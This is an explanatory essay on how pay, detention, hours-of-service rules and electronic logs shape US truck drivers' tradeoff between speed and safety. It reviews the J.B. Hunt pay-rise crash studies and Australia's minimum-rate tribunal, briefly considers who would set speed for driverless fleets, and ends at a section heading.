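# Who sets the tradeoff between speed and safety when automated agents replace workers

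## Who trades speed against safety, and who bears the risk

The speed-safety tradeoff is the choice of how much extra risk of harm to accept for faster or cheaper work. It exists in most kinds of work, but it is unusually easy to study in trucking because miles, hours and crashes are all recorded. Many people influence the tradeoff on a truck with a human driver, and the driver makes the final decisions on each trip. Some companies now run trucks, taxis and software agents with no worker making those decisions. The operator, meaning the company that runs such a system and controls its settings, can set much of the tradeoff in software in advance, for every vehicle or agent at once.

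### A late start from the dock

In an invented but ordinary trip, a truck driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. and drives an hour to a warehouse for a 7 o'clock appointment. Loading normally takes up to two hours, but the warehouse is behind, and the driver has to stay with the truck and move it up the queue. He leaves at 12:30. His last three and a half hours at the warehouse are detention time, the time a driver waits at a dock beyond what loading or unloading normally takes. His delivery is 520 miles away on open interstate with a 65 mph limit, and the receiver expects it that evening.

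Under US law, he must stop driving by 8 p.m. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, writes the hours-of-service rules. According to FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*, a driver who has had ten consecutive hours off duty may drive for at most 11 hours, and may not drive at all after the 14th consecutive hour since coming on duty. He may not drive for more than eight hours without a 30-minute break, and a weekly cap also applies (60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 in eight). Our driver's wait at the dock does not count toward his 11 driving hours, but it does count toward the 14-hour window, as even off-duty time does for most purposes. The main exception is for drivers who split their rest and spend at least seven hours of it in the sleeper berth, so it does not help a driver who was on duty in a queue.

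At 65 mph the 520 miles take eight hours, so he would arrive at 8:30 p.m., half an hour outside the window. He can drive at 75 and arrive at 7:26. He can keep to 65 and drive the last half hour illegally, which would cut into his rest and be recorded automatically by the truck's electronic logging device. Or he can park at 8:00, about 33 miles short, take his ten hours off and deliver at 6:30 the next morning. The rules turn a thirty-minute shortfall into a ten-hour delay, which is a large part of the temptation to speed.

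Truck drivers often face long waits at customers' facilities, known as detention. For *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024), the American Transportation Research Institute, the trucking industry's research organisation, surveyed drivers and trucking companies. Drivers reported detention at 39.3 percent of their stops in 2023. Among those hauling full trailer loads in ordinary box trailers, 52 percent ran out of on-duty time at a customer's facility at least once that year because of detention, and 15.2 percent did so more than ten times.

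### Who shapes the driver's choice

The warehouse that made the driver late pays little for the delay. Full-load carriers charge a median detention fee of $50 an hour, about half the $99.54 in revenue that ATRI estimates an hour of normal operation brings in. They bill for 79 percent of detentions and customers pay 55 percent of those bills, so carriers collect a fee for fewer than half of all detentions. On average, an hour of detention costs the customer roughly $22. A carrier can press harder or drop the customer, but small carriers have little leverage, and the full-load carriers surveyed said detention would have to occur at half of a customer's stops before they dropped the customer.

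The carrier sets the schedule and the pay. Almost all long-distance drivers of full loads earn piece-rate pay, which depends on output, usually miles or loads, and not directly on time. The National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) explains that this gives drivers who want more income a reason to cover as many miles as the hours-of-service rules allow. One driver told the committee's interviewers at a truck stop that when colleagues get held up, "they gotta run to try to catch it up". Our driver earns the same for his 520 miles at either speed, but at 75 he finishes earlier and gets a better start on tomorrow's miles.

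Sources disagree on how much pay he loses by waiting. ATRI found that 96.9 percent of surveyed carriers offer drivers some detention pay, with a median of $23 an hour for full-load work, compared with average driving pay of $28.14. On those figures he loses about $18 for the morning. The National Academies describe detention pay as uncommon, and without it he loses about $98. Carriers may well have detention pay policies under which many drivers seldom receive money, which would reconcile the two accounts. If ATRI's numbers are right, the lost pay is modest (1.2 percent of a full-load driver's annual income), and the pressure comes more from the clock and the next appointment.

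Schedules can make speeding almost unavoidable. In two surveys by Richard Beilock, which the National Academies cite, between 33 and 43 percent of drivers hauling produce or refrigerated freight out of Florida could not have met their schedules without breaking either the posted speed limits or the hours rules. In a 2010 national survey, the 15 percent of drivers who often received unrealistic schedules were 7.5 times as likely as other drivers to report often going more than 10 mph over the limit. Both findings rely on drivers' own reports, and drivers who speed have some motive to blame their schedules, but the findings are consistent with the arithmetic of the trip above.

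An independent driver owns his truck and works for himself or under contract to a carrier. If he finds his own loads, he keeps the revenue, pays for the fuel and the truck, and can slow down without answering to a dispatcher. But he has no larger fleet to cover his losses on a bad day, and he tends to rely on the spot market, where carriers sell single loads without a standing contract. ATRI found detention on 42.5 percent of spot-market stops, against 33.8 percent under contract.

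The law constrains only some of these choices. FMCSA limits drivers' hours but, as the National Academies note, has never regulated how they are paid. It has also been reconsidering the 14-hour window, partly because of days like this one. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2025) proposes a trial in which drivers may pause the window for up to three hours, partly because a pause may reduce the pressure to exceed speed limits. With a full pause, our driver could legally reach the receiver at 65 mph with hours to spare. The agency had dropped the same idea from its 2020 rules after many commenters predicted that carriers, shippers and receivers would press drivers to use the pause for the companies' convenience. That worry seems sound to me, because a longer window gives whoever causes a long wait less reason to shorten it.

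 After pre-tests with nine drivers, FMCSA (2026) plans to run the trial with 256 drivers in 2027 and to monitor shippers for exactly this.

Evidence that detention causes crashes is weak. A 2018 estimate by the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General linked each extra 15 minutes at a stop to a crash rate about 6 percent higher. The National Academies point out that the estimate drew its waiting times from only 28 carriers, included parcel companies with many local drivers, and ignored carrier size. Large carriers crash less, so size could explain the result instead. ATRI compared truck GPS records from nine facilities over two months of 2022 and found that detained drivers drove 14.6 percent faster on average than other drivers. This comparison measures driving behaviour more directly, but trucks that leave late also meet different traffic, which could affect their speed.

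### What ten miles an hour does

Risk analysts commonly measure a risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an expectation value. Speed raises both, because it makes a collision harder to avoid and more severe.

A truck's stopping distance has two parts. The distance it travels before the driver brakes is proportional to its speed. The distance it travels while braking grows with the square of its speed, because the brakes must remove all its energy of motion, which is half its mass times the square of its speed, and a steady braking force removes the same amount of energy in every foot. This braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the rate of slowing. The comparison below assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, braking at half the acceleration of gravity, and a truck of 80,000 pounds.

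| | 65 mph | 75 mph | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 520 miles | 8 h | 6 h 56 min | −13% |
| Distance before braking | 143 ft | 165 ft | +15% |
| Braking distance | 282 ft | 376 ft | +33% |
| Total stopping distance | 425 ft | 541 ft | +27% |
| Energy of motion | 15.3 MJ | 20.4 MJ | +33% |

A driver who goes 75 mph instead of 65 saves 13 percent of his time, but his truck carries a third more kinetic energy. If traffic has stopped 425 feet ahead, the truck can halt just in time from 65 mph, but from 75 mph, with the same driver and brakes, it is still doing about 42 mph when it reaches the stopped vehicles.

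These figures explain why the harm falls so unevenly, though they don't translate directly into a crash rate, which depends on traffic, weather and what other road users do. A fully loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as the average passenger vehicle. If it hits a stationary car at 65 mph and the two move on together, both end up at about 62 mph, by conservation of momentum. The truck slows by only about 3 mph, while the people in the car have to survive being accelerated to 62 mph almost instantly.

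### Who decides, who is exposed, who gains

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) sorts the people involved in a risk into three roles: those who decide about it, those exposed to it, and those who benefit from it. One person can hold several roles, and part of the method is to look for ethically troubling combinations.

On a human-driven truck, the driver chooses the speed, faces the physical risk, and gets some of the money. The carrier also gains and helps to decide the speed through its schedules and pay, but it risks only money and equipment. The shipper and the receiver are in a similar position, with less to lose. Other road users are third parties who are exposed to the risk without choosing it or being paid for it. Any benefit they get from cheaper freight comes to them as shoppers, whether or not this truck speeds.

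From 2016 to 2021, crashes involving combination trucks (a tractor pulling one or more trailers) killed roughly 500 truck drivers and 2,800 occupants of other vehicles a year, according to the National Academies. The occupants of other vehicles made up about 85 percent of these deaths.

This measures exposure, not blame. In a federal study of 967 large-truck crashes, published in 2006, investigators attributed 56 percent of the crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles mainly to the passenger vehicle's driver. They also judged that 22.9 percent of the trucks in the study had been going too fast for conditions. A truck driver's speed still matters in a crash that someone else starts, because it affects how much room is left to avoid the car and how hard the truck hits it.

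Whoever decides how much risk to take but bears only part of the harm will tend to accept too much of it, even without malice. Suppose that arriving tonight is worth $60 to our driver, and that the faster run adds $200 of expected harm, which is the tiny chance of a terrible crash multiplied by its cost. If he bears about 15 percent of that harm, the same as his share of the deaths, he weighs $60 against $30 and goes. Counting only him and the people at risk, the harm exceeds the benefit by $140. At that share, he would accept any run whose total harm was less than about 6.7 times his gain. Economists call the harm that falls on others an external cost.

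The example is crude because the 15 percent is an average over fatal crashes and the shipper's and carrier's gains are left out. Fines, lawsuits, the loss of a licence and conscience also make the driver bear some of the harm to others. Few people would weigh a risk of death as coolly as the calculation assumes, especially when the death could be their own. But the incentive still favours speed, and experience does little to correct it. The National Academies report that combination trucks had 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2021. At that rate, a 520-mile trip ends in a fatal crash about once in 110,000 times, so a driver can speed for a whole career, arrive early and never have one.

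A company with 10,000 driverless trucks, each covering the roughly 87,000 miles a year that ATRI gives for full-load work, would have about fifteen fatal crashes a year at the same rate. It could observe how a change of speed affects that number, which no single driver can. The operator would set the speed, and there would be no driver to get tired, be paid by the mile or face the 14-hour window that made 75 mph attractive at half past twelve. But whoever chose the speed would no longer be risking their own life. Late warehouses, waiting receivers and revenue per mile would still be reasons to go faster, and people in other vehicles would still bear the risk of a crash.

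## J.B. Hunt's pay rise and the link between truckers' pay and crashes

In 1997, J.B. Hunt, one of the largest full-load carriers in the United States, raised its drivers' pay per mile by more than a third, and crashes among its long-distance drivers fell by about half. At least four studies draw on the company's records on 11,540 of those drivers. Hunt also changed its hiring, trucks and management at about the same time, so the cause of the fall is much less clear than its size.

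### What Hunt changed

J.B. Hunt announced the rise at the end of September 1996 and put it into effect on 25 February 1997, and accounts date it to either year. *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006) gives the February date and an average rise of 39.1 percent. Other papers on the same drivers put the average between 37 and 39.5 percent. Newer drivers gained most. According to Truckinginfo's *Pay hikes bring experienced drivers to JB Hunt*, the rate for a driver with one year's experience rose from 25 to 37 cents a mile, and the rate for more experienced drivers rose from 33 to 41 cents.

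Until then Hunt had hired mostly beginners and trained them itself. Faulkiner and Belzer (2019), in *Returns to compensation in trucking*, report that Hunt closed its training school, dismissed drivers with poor safety records and recruited experienced ones with good records. Beginners made up 81 percent of new hires when Hunt announced the plan, and 5 percent by March 1997. Hunt also bought newer tractors, serviced them more often, and guaranteed drivers a trip home if they asked 14 days ahead. Truckinginfo's *JB Hunt pay package reduces driver turnover* reports that Hunt also offered bonuses for safety, customer service and saving fuel, and that turnover fell from 100 percent to 40 percent by the company's own figures.

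Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002), in *Paying for Safety*, a report to FMCSA, compared the 13 months before the announcement with 13 months under the new pay rates. They counted every crash with actual or estimated damage of at least $200. The crash rates per mile below are calculated from their other figures.

| | Sept 1995 – Sept 1996 | March 1997 – March 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Months of driving observed | 42,295 | 50,233 |
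| Average miles per driver per month | 9,155 | 9,170 |
| Crashes | 1,535 | 783 |
| Crashes per million miles | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Drivers with at least one crash | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Average pay per mile when hired | 26.2¢ | 33.0¢ |
| Average age | 38.0 | 41.6 |

The number of crashes fell by 49 percent, although the drivers covered more miles in the second period. Per mile, the fall was about 57 percent. (Faulkiner and Belzer start the second period in February 1997, which would include a few weeks at the old rates, but this hardly matters for a change so large.)

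A $200 threshold includes scraped trailers as well as serious collisions, and the records don't show whether a crash hurt anyone or whether the driver could have prevented it. Rodriguez, Rocha and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Truck Driver Wages and Working Conditions on Highway Safety*, tried thresholds of up to $2,000 on the same drivers and got much the same results, so the relationship with pay isn't limited to the most minor crashes. At the 2021 national rate for combination trucks, these drivers would have had about seven fatal crashes in the first period and eight in the second. With so few expected, the Hunt case can't show whether higher pay saved lives.

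### Better recruits, longer tenure, stronger incentives, shorter hours

The simplest explanation is that Hunt hired more experienced drivers. Faulkiner and Belzer estimate that a Hunt beginner's chance of crashing in a given month peaked at about 15 percent in the third month, and by about the tenth was no different from an experienced recruit's. At 100 percent turnover, the company always had many drivers in those early months. Once it could pay enough to attract experienced drivers, it could largely stop putting beginners on the road.

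Drivers also stayed longer. Only 28 percent of the beginners were still at Hunt after 12 months, against 62 percent of the experienced recruits who started at 37 cents a mile and 70 percent of those who started at 38. Belzer and colleagues found that each additional year with the company was associated with a roughly 16 percent lower crash risk, though the apparent benefit shrank over time and disappeared at around seven years. Some of this is because drivers learn, and some is because bad drivers leave or lose their jobs.

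Pay can also change how the same person drives. A driver who earns more than he could elsewhere has more to lose if he is fired over a crash. Economists call a wage set above the going rate for such reasons an efficiency wage. Of the possible mechanisms, this one is the most relevant to the tradeoff between speed and safety, because it changes what the driver stands to gain or lose by hurrying.

Finally, better-paid drivers might work less. Some workers aim at a certain income and ease off once they reach it, which economists call target-income behaviour. Belzer and colleagues looked for it in a University of Michigan survey of drivers at Midwestern truck stops, using 233 employees who earned their pay by the mile. Their estimates trace a curve that bends back on itself:

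| Pay per mile | Predicted hours per week |
|---|---|
| 20.0¢ | 48.9 |
| 25.0¢ | 60.1 |
| 31.4¢ | 65.1 |
| 37.8¢ | 59.9 |
| 42.1¢ | 50.6 |

When pay per mile is low, raising it leads drivers to work more, because each extra hour earns them more. Above about 31 cents a mile, they begin to use part of the raise to take more time off. In 2018, Belzer and Sedo estimated the rate at which drivers would keep to about 60 hours a week. Faulkiner and Belzer put that rate at roughly 60 cents a mile in 2018 dollars, about what J.B. Hunt paid its experienced recruits.

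The 2002 report calls its finding conclusive, which is too strong. The pay terms that produce the curve are significant only at the 10 percent level, and the hours are based on drivers' memory of a single week. The curve may also partly reflect employers' behaviour, as the report acknowledges, since carriers that pay badly may push drivers to work longer. Better evidence on how workers themselves respond to pay comes from outside trucking. The National Academies cite a randomised trial by Fehr and Goette (2007), who raised bicycle couriers' pay per trip by 25 percent for four weeks. Only the couriers with a strong aversion to losses reduced their effort within the day.

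Shorter hours can't explain much of what happened at Hunt. Average pay at hire rose from 26 to 33 cents a mile, and over that range the curve predicts a slightly longer week. Miles per driver stayed the same, though drivers may have spent less time waiting at docks, which the records don't cover.

### How much of the fall came from the pay itself

Belzer and colleagues modelled the chance that a driver who had not yet had a crash would have one in a given month, controlling for factors such as age, tenure and mileage. In the model, each extra cent in the driver's starting rate lowers that chance by about 11 percent (*e*^(−0.118) ≈ 0.89). A 10 percent pay rise after hiring is associated with a further reduction of about 6 percent.

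The first of these estimates is suspiciously large. Average pay at hire was 6.8 cents higher in the second period, and an 11 percent reduction for each cent compounds to about 55 percent, nearly the whole improvement. (In the model, the effect fades somewhat the longer a driver is observed.) That would leave almost nothing for the newer tractors, the dismissals or the older workforce to explain. Pay at hire is probably, in part, a sign of a good driver. Hunt's recruiters offered more to better candidates, and their judgement would predict crashes even if the money changed nobody's driving. The report makes a similar point about characteristics that were visible to recruiters but not to researchers.

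The estimate for drivers already at the company has a different problem, because only those who stayed until February 1997 got a rise, and drivers who stay tend to be safer. When Belzer and colleagues restricted the analysis to the 5,897 drivers whose previous experience they knew, the effect of the rise disappeared, but the effect of pay at hire barely shrank.

In their 2006 paper, Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer reach nearly the opposite result with the same company's records. They controlled for experience before and after hiring, and found that drivers who worked under both pay scales had fewer crashes under the higher one. Faulkiner and Belzer put this effect at a 1.33 percent lower crash probability for each 1 percent increase in pay, and report that pay at hire had no effect distinguishable from zero. Higher pay also made drivers less likely to leave, but in the 2006 analysis better retention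 reduced crashes only by keeping older, more experienced drivers. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer conclude that both the quality of the drivers and their motivation matter.

For a driver who stayed, the estimated reduction in crash risk from a 39 percent rise is zero in the 2002 model that includes experience, about 9 percent in the 2003 paper, 21 percent in the main 2002 model and 35 percent in the 2006 paper. Even the largest reduction may not be due to pay, because a driver who was at Hunt throughout also got a newer tractor, more predictable trips home and managers who focused more on safety at about the same time. Comparing him with his earlier self removes differences between people, but it can't separate the effect of pay from the effects of these other changes.

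The package also depended on the higher pay. Hunt could hardly have hired enough experienced drivers at 25 cents a mile, so most of the improvement in recruits and tenure required the higher rate. That rate was probably necessary for much of the fall in crashes, but we don't know how much more careful it made any given driver.

### Evidence beyond Hunt

The same 2002 report compares 102 full-load carriers. It uses crashes reported to the Department of Transportation, which involve a death, an injury or a vehicle that needs towing, so it gives more information about serious harm than the Hunt records do. Carriers whose total compensation was 10 percent higher had 9.2 percent fewer crashes. However, the carriers volunteered their pay data, and those that pay well may also maintain their trucks and train their drivers better.

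Surveys of drivers give less consistent results. Belzer and colleagues used data on 247 drivers from the Michigan survey to estimate that a 10 percent higher mileage rate reduced the chance of a crash within a year from 13.8 percent to 10.9 percent, although their model as a whole was not statistically significant. Monaco and Williams (2000) used the 1997 part of the same survey. Faulkiner and Belzer report that Monaco and Williams found only a 1.76 percent lower crash probability for an extra 10 cents a mile, which was about a third of a typical driver's rate. Monaco and Williams also found that drivers paid by the hour were 10.2 percent less likely to have had a crash.

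| Study | Drivers or carriers | Difference in pay | Difference in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belzer and colleagues | Hunt drivers | 10% more when hired | −34% |
| Rodriguez and colleagues, 2003 | Hunt drivers | 10% more when hired | −25% |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, 2006 | Hunt drivers who got the rise | 10% more | about −13% |
| Belzer and colleagues | 102 carriers | 10% more total compensation | −9% |
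| Belzer and colleagues | 247 surveyed drivers | 10% more per mile | −21% |
| Monaco and Williams, 2000 | Surveyed drivers | 10¢ more per mile | −1.8% |

All six estimates link higher pay to fewer crashes, but they are not independent. Three come from one company's records and two from overlapping surveys, and Michael Belzer, an economist at Wayne State University, is an author of all but one. The estimates also measure different things, from the risk of a crash in a month to the number of crashes at a carrier. Belzer and colleagues wrote that they could not easily settle on a single figure.

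Newer work mostly continues the pattern. Land Line, the magazine of the independent drivers' association, reports that Belzer found 1 percent fewer crashes for each 1 percent of extra pay among carriers that operate within a single state. Related research on such carriers finds fewer crashes where drivers earn more relative to the typical local household. That fits the efficiency-wage explanation, in which the effect of pay depends on how it compares with what a driver could earn elsewhere. By the same logic, a pay rise should reduce crashes less when unemployment is high, because drivers then fear losing even a poorly paid job.

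The mileage rate is the exception. *Compensation and crash incidence*, an analysis of starting pay at interstate full-load carriers, finds fewer crashes at carriers with better benefits, but either more or fewer at carriers with higher mileage rates, depending on how much they already paid. The paper suggests that piece-rate pay may be responsible. A higher rate per mile makes the driver better off, but it also increases the earnings he loses during each unpaid hour at a dock. After losing a morning to a slow warehouse, he has more reason to hurry at 60 cents a mile than at 40.

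If so, paying drivers for waiting might be safer. At the 102 carriers, the average trip of 906 miles included 3.6 hours of unpaid work. A 2004 analysis of 60 carriers by Rodriguez, Rocha and Belzer, which Faulkiner and Belzer summarise, found that 10 percent more unpaid time was associated with 2.3 percent more crashes, while the mileage rate on its own had no significant effect. *Safe rates and unpaid labour* (2019) used a national survey of long-haul drivers by the US government's institute for occupational safety, and found that drivers paid for non-driving work worked fewer hours. The paper infers that such pay would reduce fatigue and crashes, although the study measured only hours. The inference seems reasonable, because paying for time at the dock raises a driver's income without rewarding speed.

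### Whether the rise paid for itself

If higher pay saved carriers more than it cost, competition should spread it without anyone having to force them. Faulkiner and Belzer argue that higher pay did save Hunt more than it cost. They estimated a new driver's value to the company over nine months by taking the operating income expected from his miles, adjusted for the chance that he would quit, and subtracting the costs of hiring him and of his crashes. A beginner at the old rates lost Hunt $2,477 in 2018 dollars, while an experienced recruit at the new rates earned it $7,997.

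Hiring and training a beginner cost $4,251, compared with $948 for an experienced driver. A beginner's average crash cost $8,653, compared with $4,581 for an experienced driver. Experienced drivers also covered about 1,270 more miles a month, partly because Hunt gave them more loads.

The gap of $10,474 overstates the benefit of the new policy because it assumes the same 12 cents of operating income per mile for both drivers, although the experienced driver's pay was 13 cents a mile higher. Once Faulkiner and Belzer allow for the difference in pay, the company's gain from employing him shrinks to $2,783. That figure depends on assumptions about income per mile that come from company-wide accounts.

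Crash savings probably covered much less of the pay rise than some accounts suggest. Nix says in *Driver pay linked to safety*, a trade-press summary of the 2002 report, that fewer crashes allowed Hunt to recoup at least 80 percent of the rise. A rough calculation puts the share at about a quarter. At the old crash rate, the miles driven in the second period would have produced about 1,830 crashes, but there were only 783. If the 1,830 had each cost as much as the beginners' crashes, and the 783 as much as the experienced drivers', Hunt saved about $12 million in 2018 dollars. Paying an extra 6.8 cents a mile over 461 million miles cost it about $49 million in the same dollars. On these figures, the rest had to come from cheaper recruitment, lower turnover and better service. Nix's 80 percent may include savings that these records leave out, such as insurance.

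A carrier also ignores some of the benefit of a pay rise. Faulkiner and Belzer cite an average cost of $3.8 million for a fatal truck crash, in 2005 dollars, while federal rules require carriers to hold only $750,000 of liability insurance. When a small carrier can't pay the difference, the victims and the public bear it, so a pay rise could save society more than it costs and still lose the carrier money. The National Academies conclude that a full-load carrier that departs too far from the industry's usual pay and scheduling will find it harder to compete.

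### The National Academies' objections

In 2024 the National Academies reviewed this research at the request of Congress and found it insufficient to determine whether drivers' pay and working conditions affect safety. This was partly because the committee's main question was about the method of pay, and piece rates are so common that researchers have few other drivers to compare. The few who earn hourly wages tend to drive regular routes and sleep at home, and people who choose such jobs may differ from those who don't. J.B. Hunt's pay rise can't show whether the method of pay matters, because the company raised its piece rate but still paid drivers by the piece.

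The committee's objections about the level of pay apply directly to Hunt. The main studies follow drivers at a single company before and after a pay rise, with no comparison group of similar drivers whose pay stayed the same. Without one, anything else that changed between 1996 and 1998 could have caused the fall in crashes. A general improvement in road safety is an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to halve crashes in little more than a year. The other changes Hunt made at the same time are a much more serious problem, and a comparison group at another carrier would not solve it unless that carrier had made the same changes without raising pay.

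Missing data also weaken the evidence. Researchers rarely know a driver's full income, bonuses, skill, health or fatigue, and Hunt began recording previous experience only in the second period. Experience is a confounder because it raises pay and reduces crashes. Causation can also run from safety to pay, because carriers give better-paid loads and more regular schedules to drivers who have already proved safe. Regression can adjust for the factors researchers measure, but the committee stresses that it shows associations and can't establish a cause.

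A randomised trial would deal with most of this, but nobody has run one. The committee could not imagine a version that was both feasible and ethical, which seems too pessimistic. A carrier could phase in pay for waiting time terminal by terminal, in random order. Every driver would eventually get it, and the later terminals would serve as the comparison. The trial would still need enough drivers and a carrier willing to publish the results.

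The committee commissioned one new analysis, by Guo and Xiang (2024). It used data from an earlier FMCSA-funded study of 20,000 drivers at a large full-load carrier, which included a small survey about pay. The original researchers had matched each driver who crashed with five who had not, and Guo and Xiang compared the two groups (a case-control comparison). They found that the odds of a crash differed between methods of pay, by enough, in the committee's view, to justify a better study. But the original researchers had matched drivers only on years of experience and being at work at the time of the crash. The survey questions on pay were flawed, few drivers answered, and the analysis could not account for the type of driving. It therefore adds little to the evidence either way.

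The pay studies had already addressed several of these objections. They controlled for age, tenure and mileage, and allowed statistically for stable differences between drivers that the researchers couldn't observe. Faulkiner and Belzer also separated the two management periods in their models, which accounts for the new management's effect but can't show how much of that effect was due to pay. In the 2002 report, Belzer and colleagues go further, arguing that for public policy it may not matter whether higher pay attracts safer drivers or makes drivers safer, since the roads become safer either way.

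That is true for Hunt's insurers, but only partly true for other road users. Hunt said its new pay had attracted 700 experienced drivers, many of whom must have come from other carriers. The beginners it stopped hiring either left trucking or spent their first and most dangerous months at another company. Some of the crashes Hunt avoided may therefore have happened at other carriers instead. If every carrier raised pay at once, they could not all hire the best drivers away from one another. Crashes would fall only if higher pay kept experienced drivers in trucking, attracted better candidates, or changed how drivers worked. The evidence for those effects is weaker than the evidence that Hunt's own crashes fell by half.

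### Minimum rates in Australia

In 2012 Australia tried to make trucking safer by creating the Road Safety Remuneration Tribunal, which could set minimum pay rates for drivers, including independent drivers. The reasoning was that customers with strong bargaining power pushed freight rates down, and drivers made up for the lost income by driving faster and working long hours. An article in Crikey defended the tribunal on this basis, citing Belzer's research and arguing that unsafe practices would continue as long as independent drivers faced this economic pressure.

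In April 2016 a minimum-rates order for independent drivers took effect, covering long-distance work and deliveries for supermarket chains. Many of the drivers it was meant to protect opposed it, and some drove their trucks to Canberra in protest. The order did not impose the same rates on large carriers with employed drivers, so independents feared that customers would give the work to those carriers. They were also used to taking cheap loads on the way home rather than driving back empty, and a fixed minimum could price them out of that work. Parliament abolished the tribunal within weeks, before anyone could observe the order's effect on crashes.

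The Hunt studies give only limited support for such an order. Hunt's drivers were employees, and much of the improvement probably came from choosing and keeping better ones. A minimum rate for an independent driver changes his pay but not who is driving. He may hurry less if each trip pays more, but if he loses trips to larger carriers, his income can fall and the pressure on him can grow. But unlike a pay rise at a single carrier, a minimum that applies to all his competitors removes one of the strongest reasons to undercut them by driving too long or too fast.

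In 2024 Parliament tried again and gave the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, power to set minimum standards for independent truck drivers. The new law responds to some of the earlier complaints by requiring consultation with the industry and directing the commission to avoid unreasonable harm to competition and to the viability of transport businesses. It also allows orders that cover a whole chain of contracts, from the customer whose goods are on the truck to the driver. Such an order could require the customer who causes a long wait, as well as the carrier, to pay for it.

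## Electronic logs and speed limiters on human-driven trucks

Higher pay, or pay for time at the dock, changes a driver's incentive to hurry. Regulators and carriers have more often restricted how drivers can hurry. Since December 2017, the US government has required most truck drivers to record their hours on a device that is hard to falsify, which makes it riskier to drive more hours than the law allows. Many carriers also use engine software to cap their trucks' top speed. Most long-distance drivers are still paid by the mile, so they still have an incentive to hurry.

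### The end of the paper log

Federal rules have limited truck drivers' hours since 1938, but for most of that time drivers kept their own records on paper. The driver held at the warehouse until 12:30 could have written in a paper log that he came on duty at 6:30 instead of 6:00. He could then have kept to 65 mph and still reached the receiver within his 14 hours, according to his log. "We drove what we had to do to get it there," recalls Lee Schmitt, a driver for three decades, in FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*.

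Congress told FMCSA in 2012 to require electronic logs, and the requirement took effect on 18 December 2017. The agency began strict enforcement on 1 April 2018, with heavier penalties for driving without a device. According to the University of Arkansas's Walton College, the Department of Transportation had forecast that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

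*Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) compares the change in crashes at small carriers with the change at large carriers, a method called difference-in-differences. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate hardly affected them. Any effect of weather, traffic or the economy on crash numbers in 2018 should appear at large carriers too, so any extra change at small carriers could be due to the mandate. The data cover about four million roadside inspections and every federally recordable crash from January 2017 to the start of September 2018.

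The devices made drivers more likely to keep to their hours. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' account in the trade magazine MHL News, reports that the worst hours violations fell by roughly 36 percent soon after the mandate and by more than half under strict enforcement. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional violation, such as a false log, in 10.6 percent of their inspections of independent drivers. That rate fell to 8.0 percent and then levelled off at 6.0 percent, probably because inspections are rare enough for some drivers to risk a violation.

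Crashes and unsafe driving did not follow. The figures below compare weekly averages for roughly the first eight months of 2017 and 2018.

| | Independent drivers | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | +11.6% | similar rise | slight fall, not significant |
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |

Independent drivers' violations for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, rose from 248 a week to 356, or about 44 percent. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott says that speeding tickets in particular went up at small carriers. Walton College reports that the journal version of the study found a 26 percent rise in unsafe driving at single-truck carriers. This lower figure presumably excludes some of the change that carriers of every size experienced.

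The crash result is harder to interpret. The forecast reduction of 26 deaths a year was under 1 percent of the roughly 3,300 annual deaths among truck drivers and occupants of other vehicles in combination-truck crashes. Even if the forecast was right, less than nine months of data could not have revealed so small an improvement. The absence of a fall in crashes therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

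A rise of 11.6 percent would be easier to detect, but the mandate may not have caused it. Freight was booming in 2018, and small carriers depend more on the spot market, where prices rise fastest in a boom. That gives independent drivers a reason to take more loads and hurry between them, regardless of the mandate. Scott and colleagues controlled for total freight spending, the number of registered carriers and the number of inspections, and still found no improvement at small carriers relative to large ones. But an industry-wide index can't fully capture a boom that affected small carriers more strongly, and the researchers say only that crashes "may have increased".

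### Why a driver would swap hours for speed

The usual explanation is that drivers speed up to avoid losing income. A driver who used to drive 12 hours at an average of 60 mph, but logged only 11, covered 720 miles. To cover the same distance in 11 hours, he has to average 65.5 mph.

That arithmetic shows how he could recover his lost miles but not why he would want to. With unlimited freight and a fixed rate per mile, a shorter day would make speeding slightly less rewarding, because an extra 5 mph adds 60 miles over 12 hours but only 55 over 11. He would need another reason to speed up, such as a target income he is determined to reach.

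Deadlines are probably the more important reason. Freight comes in whole loads with delivery appointments, so a driver can't simply deliver 8 percent less of it. With a paper log, a driver running half an hour late lost half an hour of sleep and ran a small risk of a fine. With an electronic log, the same delay can force him to stop for ten hours and miss the next day's appointment. Each minute he saves by driving faster has become more valuable, while the chance of a speeding ticket has stayed about the same. Scott told FreightWaves that some drivers had said in advance they would be "racing against the clock".

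*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) connects this behaviour to what criminologists call offense displacement, in which some offenders switch to another offence when the authorities make one harder to commit. Switching from driving tired to speeding would put other road users in more danger if speeding kills more people than tiredness does. A federal estimate cited by FreightWaves links truck drivers' fatigue to an average of 85 crash deaths a year between 2005 and 2009, a small share of deaths in truck crashes. That estimate is probably too low, because crash investigators can't measure how sleepy a driver was. Tiredness and speed also add to each other's risks, so a rested driver at 75 mph may or may not be safer than a tired one at 65.

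Large carriers could adapt to the rule more easily. Many keep spare trailers at their customers' warehouses, so a driver can drop an empty trailer and leave at once with a loaded one. A small carrier usually can't afford the extra trailers, so its driver has to wait while the warehouse loads the one he brought. Scott and colleagues suggest more flexible hours rules as a remedy.

### A rival reading, and falsified logs

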